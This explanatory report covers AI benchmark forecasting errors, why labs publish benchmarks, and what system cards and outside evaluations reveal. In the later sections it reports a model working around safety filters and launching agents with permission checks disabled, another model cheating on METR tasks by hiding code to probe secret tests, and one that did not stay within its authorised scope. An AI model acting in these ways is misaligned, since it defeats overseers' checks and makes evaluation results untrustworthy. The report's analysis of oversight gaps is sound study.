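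Some experts expected even less progress than a straight line would give. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert expected a score of 75% on the three original tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, while members of the public expected 50%. In Epoch AI's own tests, the best score rose from at most 18.7% for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024, to 40.7% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores reaches 75% in mid-2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow, which is a different mistake from overlooking an S-shaped curve.

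The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high for another reason. According to Epoch AI, some participants guessed close to 90% because they argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve.

### Out-of-date starting scores

A forecaster who predicts the growth rate correctly will still guess too low if the best models already score above the published record. The AI Digest survey happened to test this, because the FrontierMath record rose from 2% to o3's 24% while the survey was open.

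Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that by the end of 2024, o3 had already passed the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. The o3 announcement raised the median forecast by some 40 points, from near 11% among earlier respondents to about 51% among later ones.

The later respondents guessed too high, also largely because of the starting score. They predicted a rise from 24% to 51%, which is 1.19 on the logit scale. Epoch's tests, which were used to resolve the question, gave a starting score of 18.7%. Adding the same logit rise to that score gives 43%, close to the outcome of 40.7%. The later respondents seem to have predicted the growth rate well but applied it to a score from a more generous test. Binksmith and colleagues had marked the 24% as unconfirmed because they did not know what the run had cost.

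The Cybench forecast was too low partly because it started from an out-of-date score. The survey's organisers told participants that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62%, a rise of 1.11 on the logit scale. The same rise from 45% would give 71%, so the out-of-date score accounts for about 9 of the 20 points by which the forecast fell short.

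The low starting score explains less of the miss on MATH. A footnote in Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) mentions an unpublished result of about 20% that preceded Minerva's 50.3%. If the contestants had started from 20% and assumed the same growth rate, they would have forecast about 33%.

### New methods

Past scores reflect only the methods that developers have already used. When the Hypermind contest opened, few teams had tried MATH. A reader who commented on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) recalled only two published attempts, with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Neither model wrote out its reasoning step by step or answered each problem many times so that the most common answer could be chosen. Minerva did both, after further training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. The benchmark's creators had written in 2021 that substantial progress would need better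 algorithms, not just larger models. They were right, but those algorithms came within 18 months.

If new methods explain why forecasts were too low, the largest errors should occur when a new method arrives, and forecasts should improve once forecasters have seen it work. The errors on MATH in 2022 and FrontierMath in December 2024, when o3 showed how well reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning could work, fit this pattern. So does Steinhardt's better forecast for 2023, which he made just after Minerva came out.

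Because he published his reasoning, readers can check whether he was right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible improvements and expected only some to happen. *AI forecasting two years in* divides the actual gain of 18 points among its likely sources. By his earlier estimates, a larger model accounted for about 6 points. He attributed about 8 to training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions, although its developers had done this only to make the solutions easier to read. He had considered better step-by-step reasoning, but probably not this way of achieving it. He had also forgotten that larger models usually get more training data, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, GPT-4's extra mathematical training used 1.5 billion tokens, far fewer than Minerva's.

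GPT-4's record on MMLU came mainly from greater scale, without any special training for the test, so new methods don't explain the forecasting errors there. Some forecasters may have underestimated how much money labs would spend. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. The Metaculus crowd, however, expected computing power to grow faster than it did.

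Forecasters cannot extrapolate from a method that does not exist yet, but they can check how often scores have jumped in the past. The same comment on Steinhardt's article suggests looking at how scores on older benchmarks changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Estimating a base rate would take more than this one example, however, and would have to include benchmarks whose scores changed little.

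### Benchmarks as targets

Publishing a benchmark gives developers a reason to improve their scores and material to practise on. Respondents to the AI Digest survey pointed out that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some lab employees are assigned to raise the score. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 held-out questions. This access would make the benchmark easier to optimise for, though it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems or solutions.

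SWE-bench Verified was among the most popular targets, but it fell short of its forecast. If forecasters had overlooked this effort, the most popular targets should have beaten their forecasts by the widest margins. On RE-Bench, the people who predicted 1.2 or more tended to argue that labs would optimise heavily for such tasks, but the outcome was 1.13. A few participants predicted more than 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks.

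The 2023 results on MATH and MMLU also suggest that targeting of specific benchmarks does not explain the low forecasts. Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where the record came from a paper aimed at mathematics. They missed by 14 points on MMLU, where the record came from a general improvement in language models. Targeting probably does make scores rise faster. Progress has not accelerated on WeirdML, which labs have had little reason to train for, and this is consistent with such an effect. But the 2025 forecasters seem to have allowed for the effect of targeting already, so a further correction would count it twice.

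### The best of many systems

Most forecast questions, like the one on LiveCodeBench Pro, resolve to the highest credible score from any system. Forecasters who instead imagine how well a typical good model will do therefore tend to guess too low.

The effect is strongest on small tests. The hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro has 15 problems, and a model with a 20% chance of solving each one has a 16% chance of solving five or more. If ten equally good models take the test and their results are independent, the chance that at least one solves five or more is 83%. Real models tend to fail on the same problems, so the true figure is lower, but a forecast of 14% for the best score made little allowance for luck.

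On a large test, chance adds much less. The best of ten equally good models will on average score about one and a half standard errors above their true level. If that level is 80% on a test of 500 tasks, the difference is less than 3 points, so this kind of luck can't explain a 38-point miss on MATH.

When a question asks when any system will first pass a mark, repeated testing makes an early date more likely, because each round gives systems another chance to pass by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports this objection to ForecastBench, which compares the forecasting skill of AI systems and superforecasters. Its organisers test several systems every two weeks. If each round carried an independent 2% chance of a lucky win, the chance of at least one in a year of 26 rounds would be 41%.

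A question's rules can limit the effect. In its survey, AI Digest did not count o3's early score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because, according to Binksmith and colleagues, o3 had five attempts at each problem. The answer to the question was still the best single-attempt score among all systems.

Counting every problem that any model has ever solved gives an even higher figure. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* puts this combined figure at 57%, well above any single model's score at the end of 2025. On SWE-bench Verified the combined figure was 87%, compared with 80.9% for the best model. Combined figures give a rough idea of what a slightly more consistent model could do, but as forecasts they can be too high or too low. A forecast of 87% for SWE-bench Verified would have been too high. On LiveCodeBench Pro the combined figure would have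 been too low, because GPT-5.2 solved more problems than all the earlier models together.

### How hard the tasks seem

Forecasters sometimes judge a benchmark by how hard it would be for a person. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. The mathematician Terence Tao called the FrontierMath problems extremely challenging. He thought that in the near term, solving them would take either a real expert in the field or someone like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software.

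A benchmark can also seem difficult because of the conditions under which people were tested. Computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, but they had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra and Piper's article, looked through the problems and concluded that many needed only routine calculation.

People who judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans should underestimate AI on tasks that humans find hard and overestimate it on tasks that humans find easy. A 2016 survey of experts fits this pattern fairly well. Robotics advanced more slowly than the experts expected, while language and programming advanced faster. They expected a model to write Python code for standard algorithms such as quicksort around 2026, but this happened in 2021. Progress on games was also slower than expected, which fits the pattern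 less well.

OSWorld doesn't fit this explanation either. Its tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, took students a median of about two minutes, yet the forecasts were too low. The more cautious participants did consider what is hard for a model, and thought that models would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. But they were wrong about what the test required. According to Epoch AI, models can do much of it without the graphical interface, which few people knew at the time.

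On Cybench, participants also expected labs to withhold high scores, because these would suggest an ability to carry out cyberattacks and attract scrutiny. But a score of 82% was public by the end of the year. This explanation covers only benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and it is weak even there, because the same respondents thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its own risk levels for cybersecurity and autonomy. Epoch AI's account of the low Cybench forecasts also relies on the few dozen people who explained their answers, and they may not be typical of the hundreds who gave only a number.

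### The case against a general bias

Each of these causes probably contributed to some low forecasts, but that doesn't mean forecasters generally underestimate AI, because the low forecasts were not fully independent. Epoch AI found that scores on all five of the 2025 benchmarks were strongly related, perhaps because they reflect one underlying level of ability. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that most of the survey's answers were also positively correlated, so people who expected fast progress on one question tended to expect it on most others.

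A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about an average bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.7. At 0.8 it is 1.2, and five benchmarks tell a forecaster little more than one. Nobody has measured the correlation between forecast errors well enough to choose a value, but counting every low forecast as separate evidence must exaggerate the case.

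People also remember large misses better than accurate forecasts. Steinhardt's contest had six questions, but Cotra and Piper discuss only the two on which forecasters did worst, MATH and MMLU, because their article is about language models. A reader who knows the contest only from their article would think the forecasters missed everything, though they came close on the image benchmark and the video benchmark.

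The choice of benchmarks also contributes to low forecasts. Researchers prefer to build tests on which current models do badly, and a score of 2% has much more room to rise than to fall. Forecasters can still guess too high on such tests, but almost all of their largest possible errors are underestimates.

The forecasts for the end of 2025 are the best evidence against a general bias toward forecasting too low. The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and, partly by luck, on FrontierMath. Cotra points out that she overestimated benchmark progress that year and underestimated how useful AI would be, the reverse of the errors people are usually thought to make.

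Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were also sometimes too low and sometimes too high. The survey's participants underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, and only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome. Forecasters overestimated the language models in the Forecasting Research Institute's laboratory trial. Metaculus participants gave a probability of about 37% that the official FrontierMath Open Problems index would show two or more problems solved by AI on 1 May 2026, but it showed at most one.

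Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. In May 2025, an Epoch AI researcher wrote that he expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considered even 75% reasonable. About three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and he assumed that models would soon solve most of those. He later concluded that a problem's level was a poor guide to whether models could solve it, and that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump.

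Prediction markets show a similar swing. In February 2025, a market titled *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more. By late October, a larger market on the same question gave a 57% chance to a score of 35% or less. The best score was 40.7%, between the two ranges. Neither market had many traders, so they illustrate the swing but don't measure it reliably.

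### Which corrections are justified

The best-supported corrections address a specific fault in a forecast and can raise or lower it. Forecasting on the logit scale, for example, raises forecasts near the bottom of the curve and lowers them near the top. This method requires an estimate of the ceiling, because faulty tasks can keep scores from approaching 100%. It also requires more than two early scores, because a single question can greatly change a forecast based on only two.

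The easiest improvement is probably to check the starting score. This means looking for recent results that a survey's organisers may have missed, as happened with Cybench, and making sure the starting score comes from the same kind of test as the one that will settle the question. For FrontierMath in 2025, that meant starting from Epoch's 18.7% instead of OpenAI's 24%.

A forecaster can also justify adding points to a forecast because the top score is the best of many systems' scores, but the number of points should depend on the test. It might be 15 points on a test with 15 problems and 2 or 3 points on one with 500. Past records were also the best of many scores, so a forecast that extends a series of records already includes most of this effect.

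The possibility of new methods mainly justifies widening a forecast's range. Suppose a forecaster thinks that known methods will probably bring a score to about 12%, but sees a one-in-four chance that a new method will bring it to 40%. The median should stay close to 12%, while the upper end of a 90% range should be at least 40%. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH in 2024 shows the value of a wider range. His median of 80.7% was close to the 80% median of the AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with 95% for the experts. A year later, Metaculus users saw a 7% chance that the score would exceed 97.5% and a 15% chance that it would exceed 95%.

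Forecasting software should allow wider ranges. Eli Lifland, who took part in the Hypermind contest, guessed that wider limits might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range, but he doubted that they would have done the same for the MATH result.

Raising every forecast by a fixed amount is much harder to defend. On the four 2025 benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were off by 10.1 points on average. Adding 10 points to each would have reduced the average error only to 9.8 points. The Cybench and OSWorld forecasts would have improved, but the FrontierMath forecast would have gone from almost exact to 9 points too high, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast would have risen to 98%. Adding as many points as the MATH forecast missed by would have put the FrontierMath forecast at 78%, nearly twice the actual score.

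## Why labs publish their benchmarks

Once a benchmark is public, developers can tune their models to it and its answers can leak into training data. A lab that wants a reliable measure for its own forecasts therefore has good reason to keep the benchmark unpublished. OpenAI keeps some of its tests private but has published many others, including SWE-bench Verified and GDPval. Its stated reasons for publishing are mostly plausible, though a public benchmark also brings a lab attention and influence over how people judge its competitors.

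### What labs release and what they keep

A lab can publish a benchmark's tasks, its answers or marking schemes, the software that runs and grades the test, and the models' results, or only some of these. Outsiders have to trust the results if the lab publishes nothing else. Publishing the tasks as well lets outsiders look for faults in them, and adding the software and answers lets them rerun the whole test.

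In November 2025, OpenAI's public code repository *Frontier Evals* contained two benchmarks, with instructions for rerunning them. One is PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate the main results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes marking schemes with 8,316 requirements in total, written with help from the 20 papers' authors. OpenAI also released two more papers for developers to practise on, but kept a held-out set for internal use.

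The other is SWE-Lancer, a set of more than 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the website Upwork, worth $1 million in total. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark*, released only part of the set, called SWE-Lancer Diamond and worth about half that amount, along with a ready-made software environment for running it. In July 2025 they changed the tasks so that models no longer needed an internet connection, which had been a major cause of varying scores, so scores from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

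Tasks that a lab keeps private mainly help that lab. Only OpenAI can use the private PaperBench papers to check whether a model has merely learned the public ones. Outsiders also depend on OpenAI for GDPval's automated grader, which Patwardhan and colleagues offer as a web service. The grader does not cover every published task.

Even complete code is of limited use to people who can't afford to run it. Starace and colleagues estimate that one attempt at all 20 PaperBench papers with OpenAI's o1 cost about $8,000, plus about $1,300 for automated grading. A cheaper version checks the agent's code without running it, but its scores correlate only weakly with those on the full test. Inspect Evals' *PaperBench* describes the version of the benchmark in the UK government's evaluation library as a work in progress.

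EVMbench, released in February 2026, is one of OpenAI's most open releases. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, to test whether agents can find, repair and exploit faults in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. OpenAI released the tasks and the testing software, and each task comes with an answer key, according to Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench*.

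Some of the EVMbench files contain a canary string, a distinctive marker that developers can search for to keep the files out of their training data. This works only if developers run the search and people who copy the files leave the marker in. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, points out that the public reports from which OpenAI took most of the faults were already online without the marker.

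Anthropic published the method and results of its R&D Automation Index, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the rated tasks are Anthropic's own internal work. Google DeepMind published commissioned forecasts alongside its 2024 tests for dangerous capabilities.

### The reasons labs give

One stated reason is to get companies to report the same measure. OpenAI gives this reason for publishing its tests of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing by reading its written-out reasoning. OpenAI withheld some tests that use private or restricted data, but it added results for earlier models, as far back as o1, which give forecasters the start of a trend.

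Publishing also lets outsiders check a lab's scores. OpenAI released a small library, simple-evals, to be transparent about its accuracy figures, according to the description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *simple-evals*. Within two weeks of EVMbench's publication, OpenZeppelin had reviewed part of the benchmark and concluded that at least four of its listed serious faults were not faults. One supposedly let a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract erases the order's owner after the first cancellation, so the second attempt fails.

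OpenZeppelin sells security audits, so it has an interest in showing that expert review is necessary, but any programmer can check its argument against the code. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now puts the number of faults at 117, down from 120 at launch, without explaining the change.

Labs also want to influence what people work on. OpenAI describes EVMbench as "a call to action" for developers to use AI when checking smart contracts for faults. OpenAI says in its FrontierScience announcement that such benchmarks reveal weaknesses in current models and help it decide what to improve.

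Patwardhan and colleagues want to give the public earlier evidence of AI's economic effects. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so statistics on adoption and growth show a technology's effects late. A test of office work can measure how well models do that work before many companies use them for it. Starace and colleagues also hope that PaperBench will help people monitor and forecast models' ability to do AI research.

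### Evidence of other motives

Critics suspect that labs also publish benchmarks for publicity, or choose tests that favour their own models. The second suspicion is easier to check, because a lab that chose its tests this way should usually come first on them, and OpenAI often hasn't. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led on GDPval when OpenAI published it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on both benchmarks in OpenAI's Frontier Evals collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% on PaperBench, compared with 13.2% for o1, and The Decoder reported that it could have earned $208,050 of the available $500,800 on the public part of SWE-Lancer.

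OpenAI also tried to test Claude fairly on GDPval by running it through Anthropic's own app, so that it could use a new feature for creating files. OpenAI's models came first on FrontierScience and on the exploitation part of EVMbench. But the FrontierScience result is weak evidence of favouritism, because OpenAI had removed some of the questions that its own models could answer.

PaperBench shows how easily a lab could change a ranking by changing the harness. Most models stopped work early, so Starace and colleagues tried a second harness that made the models use all the available time and work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% and lowered Claude's to 16.1%. OpenAI could have published only this comparison, but it kept the first harness for its main results, acknowledged that the second suited its own models better, and suggested that a different change might have put Claude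 ahead again.

The evidence from EVMbench is harder to interpret. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) object in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that OpenAI tested only 14 combinations of model, harness and settings, usually with each model in its maker's harness. They tested 26 and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, not OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, was best at exploiting faults. An open-source harness scored 1.7 to 5 percentage points higher than the companies' own harnesses in five of six comparisons.

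They also criticise OpenAI for including only an older Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, which found 16.7% of the faults. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found at least 35%. But Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, the day after OpenAI published EVMbench, and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the day before publication. These dates explain the choice of models well enough without favouritism.

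A lab may still be seeking publicity when it publishes a benchmark on which a rival ranks first, because publishing a result that favours a competitor makes the lab look more trustworthy. The lab may also have a stronger unreleased model. A user on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI releases new coding benchmark SWE-Lancer showing 3.5 Sonnet beating o1*, asked why the SWE-Lancer results left out o3, although OpenAI had already announced o3's score on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI did not release o3 until two months later, so the omission may be innocent. Outsiders also can't know how a lab's models ranked on benchmarks it chose not to publish.

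Critics also suspect that labs publish benchmarks to steer their rivals' work. This motive is hard to distinguish from the stated reasons, because a lab that asks other companies to report a measure is openly trying to influence them. Stronger evidence would be a lab that kept promoting a test after learning it was faulty. OpenAI instead withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and later SWE-bench Pro, but by then the best scores on both were above 80%, so little room was left to advertise further improvement.

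### The costs of publishing

Contamination is a particular risk for EVMbench because most of its faults come from reports that were already public. About 36 of its 40 code repositories date from before August 2025, and OpenZeppelin notes that GPT-5.2's training data extend to that month. To test models on material they could not have seen, Peng and colleagues collected 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026. Five agents tried to reproduce each attack, and all 110 attempts failed. In OpenAI's own tests on EVMbench, the best agent had exploited 72.2% of the selected faults.

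Contamination can't explain all of that difference, because the new tasks were harder. The agents had to work on a copy of a real blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and make a profit, without hints. When the agents only had to find the fault, the best score was higher on the new attacks (65%) than on EVMbench (47.5%). The two sets are not equally difficult, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models did well on EVMbench mainly by remembering the reports.

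Publishing a benchmark can also speed up optimisation, though it is hard to tell by how much. Exploitation scores on EVMbench rose from 33.3% for GPT-5 to 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released about six months later. All of that improvement came before OpenAI published the benchmark. Scores can therefore rise quickly without publication, so forecasters can't assume that publication caused any rise that follows it.

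Publishing tests of dangerous abilities carries a further risk, because a thief could use the exploitation tasks to improve an automated attacker. OpenAI points out that the faults are old and publicly documented, and that the attacks run on an isolated local blockchain. It also committed $10 million in credits for defensive security work. Paradigm argues that people in the cryptocurrency industry need to see what models can do to have any influence over the risk.

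Old faults are of little use to an attacker, but the testing software might help with new ones. According to Peng and colleagues, hints from people raised one agent's exploitation success rate from 65.2% to 95.7%, so an attacker who already suspects where a fault lies could gain a lot from an agent. The 110 failures suggest that unaided agents posed a limited danger to live contracts in March 2026, though later models may well do better.

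### Who could see FrontierMath

The FrontierMath dispute was about unequal access to a private benchmark. After a pilot paid for by the investor Nat Friedman, Epoch AI approached several possible funders to build a large set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It also has the solutions, except those to a held-out set of 50 problems, for which it receives only the questions. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

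Epoch's contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only in time for OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December. Epoch then disclosed the funding, but not yet OpenAI's ownership of the problems or its access to them. When OpenAI announced o3's record score, readers therefore did not know that the company had most of the answers.

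Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for the work. Some might have refused to take part if they had known, for instance because they worried about the safety of more capable models. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch accepts that it should have been more open. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start, and disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned further, harder problems.

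OpenAI had the answers but may not have used them to raise o3's score. It had reportedly agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and doing so would have ruined an expensive test. A more realistic worry is that OpenAI could run the test repeatedly during development and keep whichever methods raised the score, which could help even if no problem entered the training data. OpenAI could have paid for a similar private test elsewhere, so the access may not have made o3 much better at mathematics. But the access did make comparisons with other companies' models less fair, because their developers could not use the test this way.

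Epoch was still finishing the held-out set when it published its explanation. If the 50 held-out problems are as difficult as the other 250, a model that had benefited from the solutions should do worse on the held-out ones. But this check can detect only a large effect. For a model whose true accuracy is 20% on both groups, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 12 points could be due to chance.

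### Selective testing on Chatbot Arena

A lab can gain an advantage from private testing even on a benchmark it doesn't own. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of about two million of these contests, found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model before release. The study counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 models and 10 from Google, but none from academic groups.

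If a company tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best-scoring one, luck is likely to inflate its rating. If the versions are equally good and their ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the inflation averages about 1.5s with 10 versions and about 2s with 27.

The size of the advantage therefore depends mainly on s. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. Under a normal distribution, these gains imply values for s of about 65 and 27. Arena, which runs the ranking, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies an s of about 5. On the usual rating scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and an 11-point lead just under 52%.

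Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that this difference was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company could benefit from that error by publishing only the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model were 38 points apart, so real differences between versions probably matter more than luck.

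Arena sees the choice of a better version as a benefit, because a ranking should help companies find their best model. It also says that the effect of luck fades as users cast new votes. These arguments defend the rating well as a description of the released model, but they are less convincing for comparisons between companies, because a company that tests 27 versions can fit its model to Arena's voters much more closely than a company that tests one.

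Access to Arena's data may add to the advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge. The experiment shows that developers can train for this style of test, but it doesn't show how much the same training would raise a rating based on human votes.

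The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models. Arena put the share at 40.9% and said the researchers had claimed 8.8%. Much of the difference comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public but whose training data or code may not be. Together these total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

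Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions if there was capacity, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. These points answer the charge of secrecy better than the charge of selective reporting. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the possibility that companies were choosing their best result and hiding the rest.

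The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to about three versions at a time. Arena instead planned to label a released model's rating "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once, and to remove the label after the model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would remove most of the luck from the rating, but users still would not learn how the unreleased versions had scored. If a company tested 10 versions and released the best, its rating would not be labeled.

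## What published evaluations tell the public, and what they leave out

Like Arena's users, readers of the labs' own reports see only part of the testing. A lab tests a model many times during training and publishes some of the results in a system card. Outside testers may add their own results, but most people see only the few numbers the press reports. Each step leaves out details that a forecaster would want.

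### What a reader can check in a system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and refuses some work in biology and cybersecurity, while only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos directly.

Unless Anthropic states otherwise, the results in the card come from the final checkpoints, so readers can't see how scores changed during training. A forecaster would learn more from the scores at every checkpoint. For instance, if a score was still climbing steeply at the last one, longer training would probably have raised it further.

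Outsiders can rerun the card's public benchmarks on Fable. Anthropic helps by stating which version it tested and publishing the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Comparisons with other companies' models are weaker evidence because Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself but generally took competitors' figures from their own publications or from public leaderboards. A small lead may therefore come from a different harness or thinking budget.

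Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all of the cybersecurity tests. Most readers can't check these results, because Fable's safeguards block much of the work the tests involve.

Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use the model. Through this monitoring, Anthropic found cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or starting other agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs), which could still mean up to 1,000 in every 10 million. Nobody outside the company can read the logs to look for cases the monitoring missed.

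Some results depend on Anthropic's interpretation. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons for caution, and because Anthropic published them, readers can disagree with its conclusion. They also mean that the test can't show that the model is below the threshold.

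Anthropic also judged that the model's effect on the speed of the company's AI research was in line with current trends, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. METR later estimated, from internal data, that in October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both statements can be true if the trend was already steep, but someone who read only the card would probably have imagined slower progress.

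### Models that outsiders cannot use

Labs usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays inside the lab may never have one. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That was a problem with the model's behaviour, not a sign that its abilities had stopped improving. Hong's later test of office work used GPT-6.2 Astra, and public charts may have no point for GPT-6.1 Astra.

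A lab can also publish work by a model it hasn't released. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by such a model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can verify those results without relying on OpenAI. According to TNW, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

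Even if all 722 manuscripts are correct, readers can't calculate the model's success rate without knowing how many problems it attempted. A model that succeeded 722 times in 1,000 attempts would be very different from one that needed 100,000. The model's usefulness also depends on the cost and on how much people helped.

Gaps between internal and public models can mislead anyone who extrapolates from public scores. Suppose a lab's best internal model is always three months ahead of its best public one, and both improve by 15 ECI points a year. The public scores then understate the lab's ability by nearly 4 points, but they show the right trend, so the gap doesn't distort forecasts of later public scores.

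A changing delay misleads forecasters more than a constant one. If the delay grows from three months to six over the course of a year, the public sees only nine months of progress in that year, or about 11 points instead of 15. A forecaster might conclude that AI is slowing down, and then mistake the next release for a breakthrough. Forecasting public scores therefore also requires forecasting release decisions, which can depend on safety tests and commercial plans.

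Outside testers see some internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. The usual terms are stricter. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential. If testers find a surprising ability in such a model, the public may not hear of it until the model is released.

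### Tests by outsiders

OpenAI gave the organisations that tested GPT-5 early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards, and let some of them read the model's reasoning. It also retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods instead. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI offers to pay its testers regardless of what they find, though some decline.

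METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and tokens from the companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside evaluation can depend on the company. Besides the estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, METR (2026) calculated a third, 71 hours, by leaving out the runs in which the model cheated. Its 95% interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because, without those runs, METR had no data for several informative long tasks. In one case of cheating, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked.

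METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. Because its own test was inconclusive, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

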